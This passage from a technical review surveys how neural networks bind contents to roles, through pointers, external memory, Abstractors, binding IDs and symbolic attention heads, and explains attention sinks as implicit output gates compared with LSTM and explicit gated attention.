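| Plain recurrent network | poor | poor | poor |
| PBWM without output gates | good | poor | poor |
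| PBWM with output gates | good | good | poor |
| PBWM with output gates and pointers | good | good | good |

Output gates help with the second test, as Kriete and Noelle had already found, because the later layers receive one word at a time and so never learn that "knife" and "tire" exclude each other. Output gates don't help with the third test, because a patient stripe that has never held "knife" has not learned to represent it. With pointers, the patient stripe only has to hold an address, and it has held that address before.

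The designers wired the two sets of stripes together, chose the code for the addresses and gave the network the role of every word. The network learned when to open which gate and how to represent the words. Unlike a computer's pointers, its pointers can refer only to stripes the network has already used, and they cannot be nested arbitrarily deep.

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) of Webb and colleagues achieves a similar separation with an LSTM and an external memory. Each row of the memory has a value, which is the vector for one image, and a key, which the LSTM writes. The LSTM never receives the images themselves. When a new image with vector $z_t$ arrives, the network compares it with the stored values and passes on only the matching keys:

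$$w = \text{softmax}(M_v z_t), \qquad r_t = g_t \sum_i w_i \, [M_k(i), c_i]$$

Here $M_v$ holds the values and $M_k$ the keys, $c_i$ measures how good the match with row $i$ is, and $g_t$ is a gate. If the images are a star, a moon and another star, the second star matches the first row, and the LSTM receives the key it wrote there. It would receive the same key for a sun, a tree and another sun. The LSTM therefore cannot learn anything that holds only for stars.

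One test used *identity rules*. The network receives three images that follow the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA, and then has to complete a second row in the same pattern by choosing one of four images. Trained on only five of 100 images and tested on the other 95, the ESBN got 99.2% right and a transformer 67.1%. A Neural Turing Machine, which also combines an LSTM with an external memory but keeps no separate columns for keys and values, got 64.9%. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020), which compares the two memory networks on a similar task, attributes the difference to that separation, since both search their memory by content in the same way. All three networks normalised the image vectors within each problem. Without that step, the ESBN performed at chance on the simplest task, telling "same" from "different".

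The third design changes attention itself. Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, observe that ordinary attention computes a relation between two items (the match of query and key) and then mixes it with the content of one of them (the value). Their module, the Abstractor, keeps the queries and keys but replaces the values with *symbols*, learned or fixed vectors that identify an item without describing it:

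$$A_i = \sum_j \bar{R}_{ij} \, s_j$$

where $\bar{R}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from item $i$ to item $j$ and $s_j$ is the symbol for item $j$. In the simplest version, the symbol depends only on the item's position. Take the sequence Ada, Ben, Ada, and suppose that a match scores 4 and a mismatch 0. Leaving aside its match with itself, the last item gives the first a weight of 0.982 and the second a weight of 0.018, so the output is 0.982 $s_1$ + 0.018 $s_2$. Carla, Dora, Carla gives exactly the same output, while Ada, Ben, Ben gives mostly $s_2$.

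*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) places the Abstractor in a family of designs that pass on relations between objects but not the objects' features. Altabaa and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers need more data to learn relational tasks because they have to learn to separate relations from content.

### Binding IDs

Language models can answer questions about Ada and Ben even though they have no pointers and no rule against mixing relation with content. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) examines how they do this, mostly in the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. A typical text said that one person lives in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where one of them lives.

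They propose that the model gives each pair a *binding ID*, a kind of internal number, and adds it to the vectors of both members:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $e$ is the entity (Ben), $a$ the attribute (Thailand) and $k$ the number of the pair, counting from 0. The vector at "Ben" is the sum of a part for Ben and a part for "pair 1", and the vector at "Thailand" contains its own part for "pair 1". To answer a question about Ben, the model finds his ID and then the country with the same ID.

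If this is right, swapping the IDs should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt averaged over 500 samples to estimate the difference between the two IDs, $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ for countries and the corresponding difference for people. They then added each difference to the first vector and subtracted it from the second. The table shows the share of answers that still matched the original text.

| IDs exchanged on | Question about first person | Question about second person |
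|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Both, with random vectors of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is especially convincing. Two exchanges cancel each other out, as they should if the model only checks whether the IDs agree, whereas mere damage to the vectors would have added up. (The scores include a correction, because the model somewhat favours whichever country comes later in the text.)

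The IDs depend little on word position. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position signals so that the two people appeared to have traded places, the answers hardly changed. The IDs also transfer between tasks. With three pairs, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33. IDs from the same task gave 0.88, IDs from sentences about who likes which fruit gave 0.80, and IDs from coloured shapes gave 0.71. The exchanges worked better in larger models, and every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families had binding IDs.

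A binding ID resembles a register number that the model assigns by itself. Both members of a pair carry the same ID, and the model has to search for it, whereas with the pointers of Kriete and colleagues, one member contains the address of the other. Feng and Steinhardt studied what the vectors contain. They suspected that some attention heads compare IDs, but left open how the model performs the search.

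Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which a model does not use binding IDs. In a multiple-choice format that lists the options before the question, a 13-billion-parameter model stored each letter and its option together at the end of the option, which they call *direct binding*. Copying the vectors for the last token of "Negative" and the space after it from another prompt almost completely changed the letter that the model chose, although these tokens were the same in both prompts. If the model had used binding IDs, the copy should have made no difference, because the option and its ID would also have been the same.

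*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks and found that they combine three mechanisms. The positional mechanism finds an item by its place in the context. It works well near the beginning and end but is diffuse and unreliable in the middle. There the models depend more on a lexical mechanism, which finds the item by the word it is paired with, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item. Feng and Steinhardt's IDs number the pairs in order, so they look much like the positional mechanism. Most of their experiments had only two or three pairs, so there was little or no middle where that mechanism could fail.

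### From tokens to variables and back

In the texts about Ada and Ben, each pair needs a tag but no particular role. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied a task in which the roles matter and the model has to infer them. The task used identity rules, with words instead of images. Llama3-70B was given two complete examples and the beginning of a third, such as "Ada Ben Ada, Carla Dora Carla, Emil Finn". The next word is Emil under this ABA rule, but it would be Finn under an ABB rule. The model got 95% right, even though the actual tokens were random English ones that gave no clue to the rule.

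Yang and colleagues describe three kinds of attention heads that act in sequence. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, turn tokens into variables. At the second "Ada", these heads attend to the first "Ada" and pass on its position within the example, which amounts to the variable "A". *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, continue the sequence of variables. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the last item of each example, which is represented as "A", and predict that "A" comes next. *Retrieval heads*, in the late layers, turn the variable back into a word by attending to "A" in the unfinished example and retrieving "Emil".

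The symbol abstraction heads closely resemble an Abstractor, but they developed through training rather than by design. Their values carry mainly a token's position, although values in a transformer can also carry its identity. The retrieval heads do the reverse, with variables in their queries and keys and words in their values. They select what to read out by its role, as the queries did in the Brown group's networks, but here the input contains no token for the role.

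To find these heads, Yang and colleagues patched their outputs, copying them from one prompt to another. "Ada Ben Ada" and "Ben Ada Ada" both end in Ada, but Ada has the role A in the first and B in the second. Patching a head's output at the last word changes nothing if the output represents only the word, but should shift the answer from Emil to Finn if it represents the role. The answer shifted when they patched early layers at the ends of the examples and middle layers at the end of the prompt. For the retrieval heads, they used two prompts with the same rule but different words in the roles, and the effect appeared in still later layers. In each case a fairly small set of heads was responsible.

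The researchers also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero for all three kinds. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same result.

Symbolic induction heads do not seem to be ordinary induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Scores for the two kinds of head were only weakly correlated (0.13). Symbolic induction scores correlated strongly (0.82) with scores for producing *function vectors*, compact representations of the task that a model infers from examples in its prompt. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and the heads that produce function vectors are essentially the same.

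The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of heads mostly reflect the role but retain some information about the word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models, like people, reason better about some contents than about others. The evidence comes from a single model, and the patching scores average over just 20 prompts that it had answered correctly.

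### Which training data produce the mechanism

Perhaps transformers bind contents to roles because attention is already a form of binding. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, interprets queries and keys as roles, values as contents, and attention as an approximate way to retrieve a role's content. On this view, the approximation breaks down when keys overlap or attention spreads over many tokens. Yang and colleagues also note that transformers benefit from a built-in comparison between items and from separating what they search by from what they retrieve.

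Nobody can retrain Llama3-70B without these features to see what happens, but Li and Webb (2026) did this with smaller networks in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*. They trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small (12 layers and about 90 million parameters) from scratch on a shorter version of the task. The network sees one example of the rule ABA or ABB, followed by two more tokens, and has to supply the next token. After "Ada Ben Ada Emil Finn" the answer is Emil, and after "Ada Ben Ben Emil Finn" it is Finn.

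The networks developed symbol abstraction heads much like those in Llama. Patching pointed to three heads in one early layer, which attended from the third token to the earlier matching token. Their output depended on the rule and hardly on the words.

What came next was different. The small networks had no symbolic induction heads and no retrieval heads. Instead, the vector at the last position holds both candidates, Emil in a subspace for role A and Finn in a subspace for role B, and the later layers rotate these subspaces if the rule requires it. Suppose that each candidate takes up a single number, $a$ or $b$, and that the output layer reads only the second number. Under ABB the network leaves the vector $(a, b)$ alone and the output is $b$. Under ABA it turns the vector by 90 degrees:

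$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -b \\ a \end{pmatrix}$$

and the output is $a$. This has the effect of an output gate, but it works by moving both candidates and doesn't need to weaken either.

Simple classifiers trained on the vectors at the last position support this account. Under ABA, "Emil has role A" and "Emil is the answer" are both true or both false, so a classifier trained on ABA prompts could be detecting either. Under ABB, exactly one is true. Li and Webb therefore trained classifiers on one rule and tested them on the other. The classifiers always detected the role in layers 0 to 4 and always detected the answer from layer 7 on. The change happened in layers 5 and 6.

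So a trained network can share the first step with Llama but apply the rule differently. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads develop only with more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but have not tested this. The shorter task may also have made the heads unnecessary, since the two candidates are always the last two tokens, so the network never has to search for them.

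Li and Webb compared many networks by their *flip rate*. They averaged the vectors at the third token over many ABA prompts and over ABB prompts with the same words. The difference between the two averages represents the change of role independently of any particular word. The flip rate is how often a network gives the answer that the other rule requires when this difference is added at the third token in every layer on new prompts. A network that only recognises particular words should not flip.

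| What varied | Little diversity | Much diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% when all are | 98% when none are |

Greater diversity gave a higher flip rate in all four comparisons, but some comparisons are more informative than others. Networks trained on very few examples memorised them and failed on new prompts, so they unsurprisingly had no abstract roles. The comparison between two rules and ten also changed the length of the rules, because the two were patterns of three tokens and the ten were patterns of five, such as ABCBA.

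The comparison in the last row is the most informative about when binding forms. Suppose that during training Ada and Emil appear only in role A, and Ben and Finn only in role B. A network can then identify the rule from the third token alone. If that token is Ada, the rule must be ABA. Networks trained this way were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind but showed almost no sign of the mechanism. With a small vocabulary, they also failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles in the test, putting Ben and Finn in role A. The split-set control in the Brown group's study removed the need for a register in the same way.

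With a larger vocabulary, networks learned the rule and passed the reversed test even when every token had a fixed role in training, probably because learning the role of each of thousands of tokens is harder than learning to compare them.

In networks with small vocabularies, the mechanism appeared late. Li and Webb normally measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy. When they trained the networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens far beyond that point, the flip rate eventually rose steeply, long after accuracy was high. The pattern resembles *grokking*, in which a network first fits its training data and much later finds a solution that generalises, except that these networks could already handle new prompts before the flip rate rose.

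A much smaller network skipped the early phase. With 50 tokens, the flip rate when accuracy converged was 0% for the usual 12-layer network and 96.2% for a two-layer network with about half a million parameters, though the smaller network took longer to learn the task. Li and Webb think it had too little capacity for the statistical shortcut and so had to find the rule straight away. If they are right, a large network may be less likely to have the mechanism than a small one with the same good scores, at least when the data are monotonous and training stops early.

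### Binding without attention

Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer one at a time, using varied data (10,000 tokens). Giving every position its own feed-forward weights left the flip rate at 100%, the same as in the ordinary transformer. Using the same matrix for queries, keys and values, which removes the separation between searching and retrieving, also left it at 100%. Replacing the multiplication of queries and keys with a small network that scores each pair lowered it to about 90%.

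Finally, Li and Webb tested a model without attention, a plain multilayer perceptron that receives all the tokens as one long vector and passes it through four blocks. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. As in the transformer, the rate fell as more tokens had a fixed role. They conclude that the diversity of the data, not the architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

The flip rate is weaker evidence for the perceptron than for the transformer. In the transformer, Li and Webb changed the vector at a single token, and the rest of the network had to use the altered role. A perceptron has no separate vector for each token, so they changed its whole hidden state. The result shows that the perceptron represents the difference between the two rules consistently, whatever the words. It doesn't show that the perceptron has anything like a symbol abstraction head, and Li and Webb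 leave open how it solves the task. The prompts also always had five tokens in fixed places, so the test didn't require the network to find an item wherever it appeared, as attention can.

In a second task, the network reads two pairs and then one of the names, as in "Ada friendly Ben tall Ben", and has to answer "tall". Li and Webb estimated a vector for "first pair" and one for "second pair" at the final name, then swapped them in tests with names not used in the estimate. After the swap, both the transformer and an eight-block perceptron gave the other person's attribute every time. However, with a vocabulary of five tokens, the transformer did so only 23% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for larger vocabularies.

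When every token was always a name or always an attribute, the flip rate fell from 100% to 44%, a smaller drop than in the task with rules. The smaller drop makes sense because the fact that "Ben" is always a name doesn't determine which attribute is his, so the network still has to bind the two.

The built architectures are still useful because they can learn from less data. The ESBN needed only five images to learn identity rules that it could apply to new ones, whereas Li and Webb's networks needed hundreds of different tokens for the mechanism to form promptly, and most of those networks trained on millions of prompts. Architecture also affected the speed of learning within those experiments, where the transformer reached its best accuracy after about 20,000 training steps and the perceptron after about 40,000.

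## Switching an attention head off: attention sinks as output gates

In the Brown group's task, the answer to every question was in one of the registers, so the heads always had something to retrieve. In ordinary text, a head often has nothing relevant to retrieve. A head that links people to countries is useful after "Ben lives in" but not at a comma. An LSTM can close its output gate at such points, but the standard attention formula has no such gate.

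### A head that cannot output nothing

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head always passes on some mixture of values. Low scores don't prevent this, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If Ada, Ben and Carla all score −10, each gets a weight of one third, just as they would if they all scored 10. The head then adds the average of three irrelevant values to the residual stream.

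Trained language models get around this by sending the unwanted attention to a token that adds almost nothing to the head's output. This token, called an *attention sink*, is usually the first in the text, and often just marks the beginning. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across all layers, and 83% in one layer.

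The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so its key and value stay the same whatever tokens follow. It usually also carries massive activations, which are a few extremely large numbers that early layers write and late layers cancel. Sinks can form without them. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models that had almost no massive activations but still had sinks.

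A sink can switch a head off only if the sink's value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that this holds in several released models. Fu and colleagues then set the first token's value to zero in two Qwen3 models. Doing this only in heads that gave the sink more than 75% of their attention hardly changed the average score on nine benchmarks (from 70.36 to 70.38 in the model with 8 billion parameters). Doing it in every head lowered that model's average to 64.10 and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 75 to 50, so some heads with weaker sinks evidently use the first token's value. Fu and colleagues call the loss negligible, which fits the larger model, whose average fell by only one point, but not the 8-billion-parameter model.

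In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether training produces a switch of this kind when a task requires one. They trained a single head on random vectors. It had to output zero for vectors on one side of a fixed direction and reproduce the others, so it could not succeed by always staying off. In the runs they tested, training produced a sink with a value near zero and directed the first group's attention to it. In principle, the head could instead have mixed several values that cancel each other out, but that becomes harder as attention concentrates on one token. They prove that if a head gives a sink 95% of its attention and outputs exactly zero, the sink's value can be at most one nineteenth as long as the longest value in the context.

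### The gate in the equation

Fu and colleagues show that a sink with a value of zero has the same effect on a head as an output gate. Let the sink be token 0, and let $z_j$ be the score of token $j$ and $A_j$ its attention weight. Because $v_0$ is close to zero, the sink drops out of the head's output:

$$o = \sum_{j=0}^{t} A_j v_j \approx \sum_{j=1}^{t} A_j v_j$$

The weights still in the sum add up to $1 - A_0$. Dividing each of them by this total gives new weights, $\tilde{A}_j$, which add up to 1. These are the weights that the head would have used if the sink had not been there. The output is therefore

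$$o \approx (1 - A_0) \sum_{j=1}^{t} \tilde{A}_j v_j$$

The sum describes what the head reads, and the factor in front of it describes how much of that gets through. This factor is the implicit gate:

$$G = 1 - A_{\text{sink}}$$

It also has the form of a sigmoid, like the gates of an LSTM. If $D$ is the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over all tokens except the sink, then

$$G = \frac{D}{D + e^{z_0}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{z_0 - \log D}} = \sigma(\text{LSE} - z_0)$$

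LSE stands for log-sum-exp, the logarithm of $D$. When one token scores far higher than the rest, the LSE is close to that token's score.

Suppose that at a comma the other tokens have a log-sum-exp of 1 and the sink has a logit (attention score) of 4. Then $G = \sigma(-3)$, which is about 0.05. The sink takes 95% of the attention, and the head's output is a twentieth of what it would be without the sink. At a question about where Ben lives a few words later, "Thailand" gets a logit of 7. The log-sum-exp rises to about 7, and if the sink's logit is still 4, $G$ rises to $\sigma(3)$, or about 0.95.

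The log-sum-exp also grows with the number of tokens. A thousand tokens that all score 0 have a log-sum-exp of 6.9, which would open this gate to 0.95 even though none of them matches the query. To stay off in a long text, the head has to give irrelevant tokens lower scores or the sink a higher one.

The formula may explain a failure that made sinks well known. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts that Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink while trying to process very long texts efficiently by keeping only the latest tokens in memory. Their models worked until the first few tokens fell out of memory, and then made far worse predictions. Keeping four initial tokens solved the problem. If a model loses its sink, then $A_{\text{sink}}$ is zero and every gate that depended on it is fully open.

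### How it compares with an LSTM's output gate

An LSTM computes its output gate from a weighted sum of the current input and the previous hidden state. The sink's logit turns out to be a similar sum. It is the product of the current query and the sink's key, and the query is itself a linear function of the vector $x_t$ at the current position. Sun and colleagues found that sink keys hardly vary from text to text. If the key is constant, and leaving aside the signals that mark position,

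$$z_0 = w \cdot x_t, \qquad G = \sigma(\text{LSE} - w \cdot x_t)$$

where $w$ combines the head's query matrix with the sink's key. The term $-w \cdot x_t$ does what the weighted sum does in an LSTM gate, so the current state can open or close the head.

The log-sum-exp has no counterpart in the LSTM equation. It makes the gate open when the context contains a good match for the query, whereas an LSTM's output gate does not take the contents of the memory cell as a direct input. The LSTM also has a gate value for each cell, while $G$ is a single number for the head's whole output. In this respect a head is closer to the 1997 LSTM, where a block of cells shared one output gate.

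Neither gate erases what it blocks. A noticeable difference in the Brown group's networks was that closing the gate on one item meant opening it wider for another. The sink removes most of this difference because the other item can be a token that delivers almost nothing. The queries in those networks selected which register to read, and $G$ adds control over how strongly the head reads.

However, the implicit gate does not always switch a head off completely. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) reports that in small language models, the first token's value vector was 0.42 times as long as ordinary value vectors with 124 million parameters and 0.36 times as long with 350 million. A head in these models that attends only to the sink therefore still has a nonzero output, though that output is the same each time.

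### Giving heads a real gate

If a sink is a substitute for an output gate, a model with a real output gate should need sinks less. In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort added gates to attention to remove extreme values inside BERT and vision transformers. Such values make it hard to store a model's numbers with low precision. According to Qiu and colleagues, the gates reduced both these values and the extreme concentration of attention.

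Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, studied gates in much larger language models and name the LSTM as an early example of the technique. Their best gate multiplies the output $Y$ of each head by a sigmoid of the vector $X$ at the current position:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

where $W_\theta$ is a matrix of learned weights. They compared more than 30 variants. The table gives results for the 15-billion-parameter model, which uses about 2.5 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

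| Gate | Mean gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On each number in a head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the output, but shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, but independent of the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the output, but never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

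The first two gates can do everything that a sink does, and they nearly eliminate the sink. Each of the other four lacks part of that ability. A gate that stays above 0.5 can't switch a head off, and the sink remains almost unchanged. A gate shared between heads can't turn one off while another is active. A gate on the values depends on the earlier token, not the current one, so it might weaken Ben's value for all later queries but couldn't block it for a comma and let it through for a question.

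Sun and colleagues tested the role of the current state more directly. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and measured the sink ratio, which indicates how widespread sinks are among the heads. This measure differs from the share of attention in the previous table. Without gates, the sink ratio was 46.0%.

| What determines the gate | One gate per channel | One per head | One for all heads |
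|---|---|---|---|
| The current state | 4.5% | 6.4% | 31.2% |
| A learned constant | 42.2% | 41.3% | 44.3% |

A gate that depended only on the token's position left the ratio at 41.1%. One that depended on the token's embedding, which represents the word without its context, lowered it to 31.1%. The token's identity, such as whether it is a comma, therefore seems to help somewhat, but most of the effect requires information about the context. Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 in all these models, so the ones without sinks predicted text about as well as the others.

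Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are implicit gates, which a model stops using when it has an explicit one. The two studies support this well, because they used different models and both found that the gate had to be specific to each head and depend on the current state. In both, a gate shared by all heads still left a substantial sink.

The gates may also have made sinks rarer by weakening the push towards them during training. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that a gate changes the error signals throughout training. When many positions attend to one token, their error signals converge on that token's value, and a nearly closed gate weakens these signals, as it does in an LSTM. But weaker signals alone can't explain the results. The gate that didn't depend on the input had a mean value of 0.335, so it must have weakened the signals too, yet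 the sink still received 36.4% of the attention. Kim and colleagues argue that the gate does more than shrink everything equally. In a gated model with a billion parameters, it reduced patterns associated with sinks more than other patterns, and the difference nearly disappeared when they replaced each head's gate values with their average.

### What a built gate adds

Gates improve predictions mainly for reasons other than removing sinks. Qiu and colleagues found that the gate on the values achieved most of the improvement in perplexity while leaving well over half of the sink in place. They attribute part of the gain to the gate's nonlinearity. Without it, a head's value and output matrices are two linear steps in a row, which can do no more than a single linear step.

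Wang separates two benefits. *Abstention* means that a head can attend to nothing, and *noise filtering* means that it can weaken individual values because of their content. To provide abstention alone, Wang used a *sink parameter*, a learned number $b$ for each head that takes part in the softmax like the score of an extra token but has no value:

$$A_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

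For filtering, Wang used gates on the values, which also provide some abstention when they are the only addition.

In models with 10 million parameters, the sink parameter reduced the prediction loss by 0.0185 nats (units of the natural logarithm). With 124 million parameters, the reduction was only 0.0052, although heads sent more of their attention to the sink parameter. Wang suggests that larger ordinary models get better at using the first token to imitate abstention, so a built-in mechanism helps less. If so, training makes up for a part that the designer left out. The trend is uncertain beyond 124 million parameters, because three runs with 350 million gave reductions of 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026.

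Filtering the values became more useful as the models grew. When the largest models already had a sink parameter, adding a gate on the values reduced their loss by a further 0.008 to 0.009 nats. These gates resemble input gates because their settings depend on an item's own content and not on the query. Token identity explained about 80% of the variation in these settings, and the gates weakened punctuation and articles most.

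In another experiment, Wang added unrelated content to the shortest quarter of the value vectors in each head. A moderate amount raised the loss by 0.110 nats in the ordinary 124-million-parameter model, but by only 0.021 in the model with a sink parameter. The second model was attending less to the corrupted values, which got 20% of its attention, compared with 36% in the ordinary model. In the grammar task, the output gates of the 1997 LSTM gave similar protection against half-learned memory.

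Wang also tried a gate that could only move attention from one item to another, because the weights still had to add up to 1. The gate opened almost completely during training and brought no measurable benefit.

### Other explanations of sinks

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, explain sinks as a defence against over-mixing. Attention mixes information from different positions, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar for the model to tell apart. Attending to the first token reduces the mixing. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) applies this explanation to diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right. The sinks in these models change position, and adding a dedicated token to serve as a stable sink improved the models' performance.

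This account is compatible with the gating one, because it gives a reason for turning heads down and the gate formula describes how a sink does it. Wang summarises a theoretical result by Súkeník and colleagues that connects the two. It shows that a sink pattern is equivalent to an output of zero, and that sinks act as switches that prevent excessive smoothing. But over-mixing can't be the only reason for sinks, because it builds up over many layers, and Fesser and colleagues produced a sink in a model with just one layer.

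Sun and colleagues also propose that sinks help a head concentrate on nearby text by reducing the influence of distant tokens. They observed that heads with sinks mostly attend to tokens close to the current one. They then trained models on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens but ignored prediction errors near the beginning of each sequence. When they counted errors only from position 1,024 on, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, with no change in perplexity. Counting only from position 2,048 on reduced it to 1.2%, though perplexity rose from 10.1 to 10.6. Changing the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens while still counting the early errors had little effect.

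A preference for nearby text would fit the gating account, since a gate can shut out distant material. But the experiment counts against the simplest version of that account, in which softmax alone forces models to develop sinks, because all these models used the same softmax and their attention weights still had to add up to 1. Rizwan and colleagues report a similar result in models with about a million parameters, where changing the training objective removed almost all of the sink. Adding a gate did not reproduce the effect that Qiu and colleagues had found, although results from such small models are weak evidence about large ones. Softmax makes it difficult to switch a head off, but the training data and objective also seem to determine whether the model solves this with a sink. With thousands of tokens in the context, a head might instead spread its attention so widely that the irrelevant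 values largely average out, though Sun and colleagues did not test this.

Some sinks, which Fesser and colleagues call *broadcast* sinks, conflict with the gating account. Many positions attend to them, as with other sinks, but their value vectors have a normal length, so they add nearly the same vector to all those positions. DINOv2, a large vision transformer, has both kinds. Most sinks in its early and middle layers have value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while sinks in deeper layers have value vectors of normal length.

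To test the difference, Fesser and colleagues set the value of each kind of sink to zero. This changed the model's final representations considerably for the broadcast sinks, but hardly at all for the sinks with short values. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image had much less effect than zeroing it. The output of these sinks therefore depends little on the image, and is more like a constant that the head adds than information about the input.

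When Fesser and colleagues trained another vision transformer with the output gate of Qiu and colleagues, the number of sinks that switch heads off fell from 0.25 per image to zero, while the number of broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. A gate can replace only the sinks that work as gates, and it may lead the model to develop others. The proportions may be quite different in language models, since tokens in these vision transformers can attend in both directions. Still, Qwen3-8B had large losses when Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value in every head, which suggests that its first token also does more than switch heads off. Fu and colleagues note that punctuation marks can attract a lot of attention while carrying information from the preceding text. Since attention alone can't distinguish the two kinds of sink, they recommend identifying gates by a large attention weight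 together with a short value vector.

### Sink parameters and gates in released models

Several companies now give attention heads a built way to switch off. Fu and colleagues sort released models by their attention mechanism, and Rizwan and colleagues describe Kimi K3:

| How heads can switch off | Model families |
|---|---|
| Only by attending to ordinary tokens such as the first | Llama 2 and 3, Qwen2 and Qwen3 |
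| Sink parameter | gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4 |
| Explicit gate on the output | Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, Kimi K3 |

Kimi K3 has this gate in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size recurrent state and also has a forget gate.

The gate formula applies to a sink parameter exactly, because the parameter has no value vector at all. The proof is the same as before, with $b$ in place of the first token's score:

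$$G = \sigma(\text{LSE} - b)$$

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) gives a separate proof and describes $b$ as a threshold. A head whose scores stay below this threshold adds little to the residual stream, but the relative weights of the tokens do not change.

The gate that ordinary transformers develop depends on both the log-sum-exp and a weighted sum of the current state, and each of the two built mechanisms keeps one of these. The sink parameter keeps the log-sum-exp and replaces the weighted sum with a constant. The explicit gate keeps a weighted sum, as an LSTM does, but drops the log-sum-exp, so it does not depend on how well anything in the context matches the query.

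Adding a sink parameter or a gate improves performance a little. In models with 2 billion parameters that Fu and colleagues trained from scratch, the average benchmark score was 45.5 with ordinary attention, 46.4 with a sink parameter and 46.3 with a gate. The benefit can be much greater when developers extend a model to longer texts than it was trained on. Qiu and colleagues extended models from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens without further training. On a test of long-context abilities, the gated and ordinary models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens before the extension, but at 128,000 tokens the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks work poorly after the extension because they depend on a delicate balance of attention scores, which the extension changes.

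A built-in switch doesn't always stop layers from attending to the first token. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang found that the sink parameter received 48% of the attention in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and 34% in layers that attend to the whole text. The first token received only 0.3% in the nearby-token layers. Six of the whole-text layers still gave it 9% to 17%, but its value vector there was at least as long as an ordinary token's, so those layers apparently used it as content.

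In DeepSeek-V4, by contrast, Fu and colleagues report that the first token still serves as a sink alongside the parameter. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a similar result for a parameter like the one in gpt-oss. It absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the parameter out of the final design, partly for this reason and partly because it made the model more complicated. The first token may remain a sink because its score can change with the current state, while the parameter cannot, but that would not explain why gpt-oss behaves differently.

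## Keeping a value over time: recurrent networks with and without gates

Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network carries forward only its current state, so it has to keep Ada's name in that state until the question mark. An LSTM has a forget gate for this, while a plain recurrent network would have to learn some other way to keep a value.

Small differences in how much the network keeps at each step add up quickly. If it multiplies a stored value by 0.9 at every step, almost nothing is left after 100 steps. If it multiplies by 0.99, more than a third remains:

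$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003, \qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

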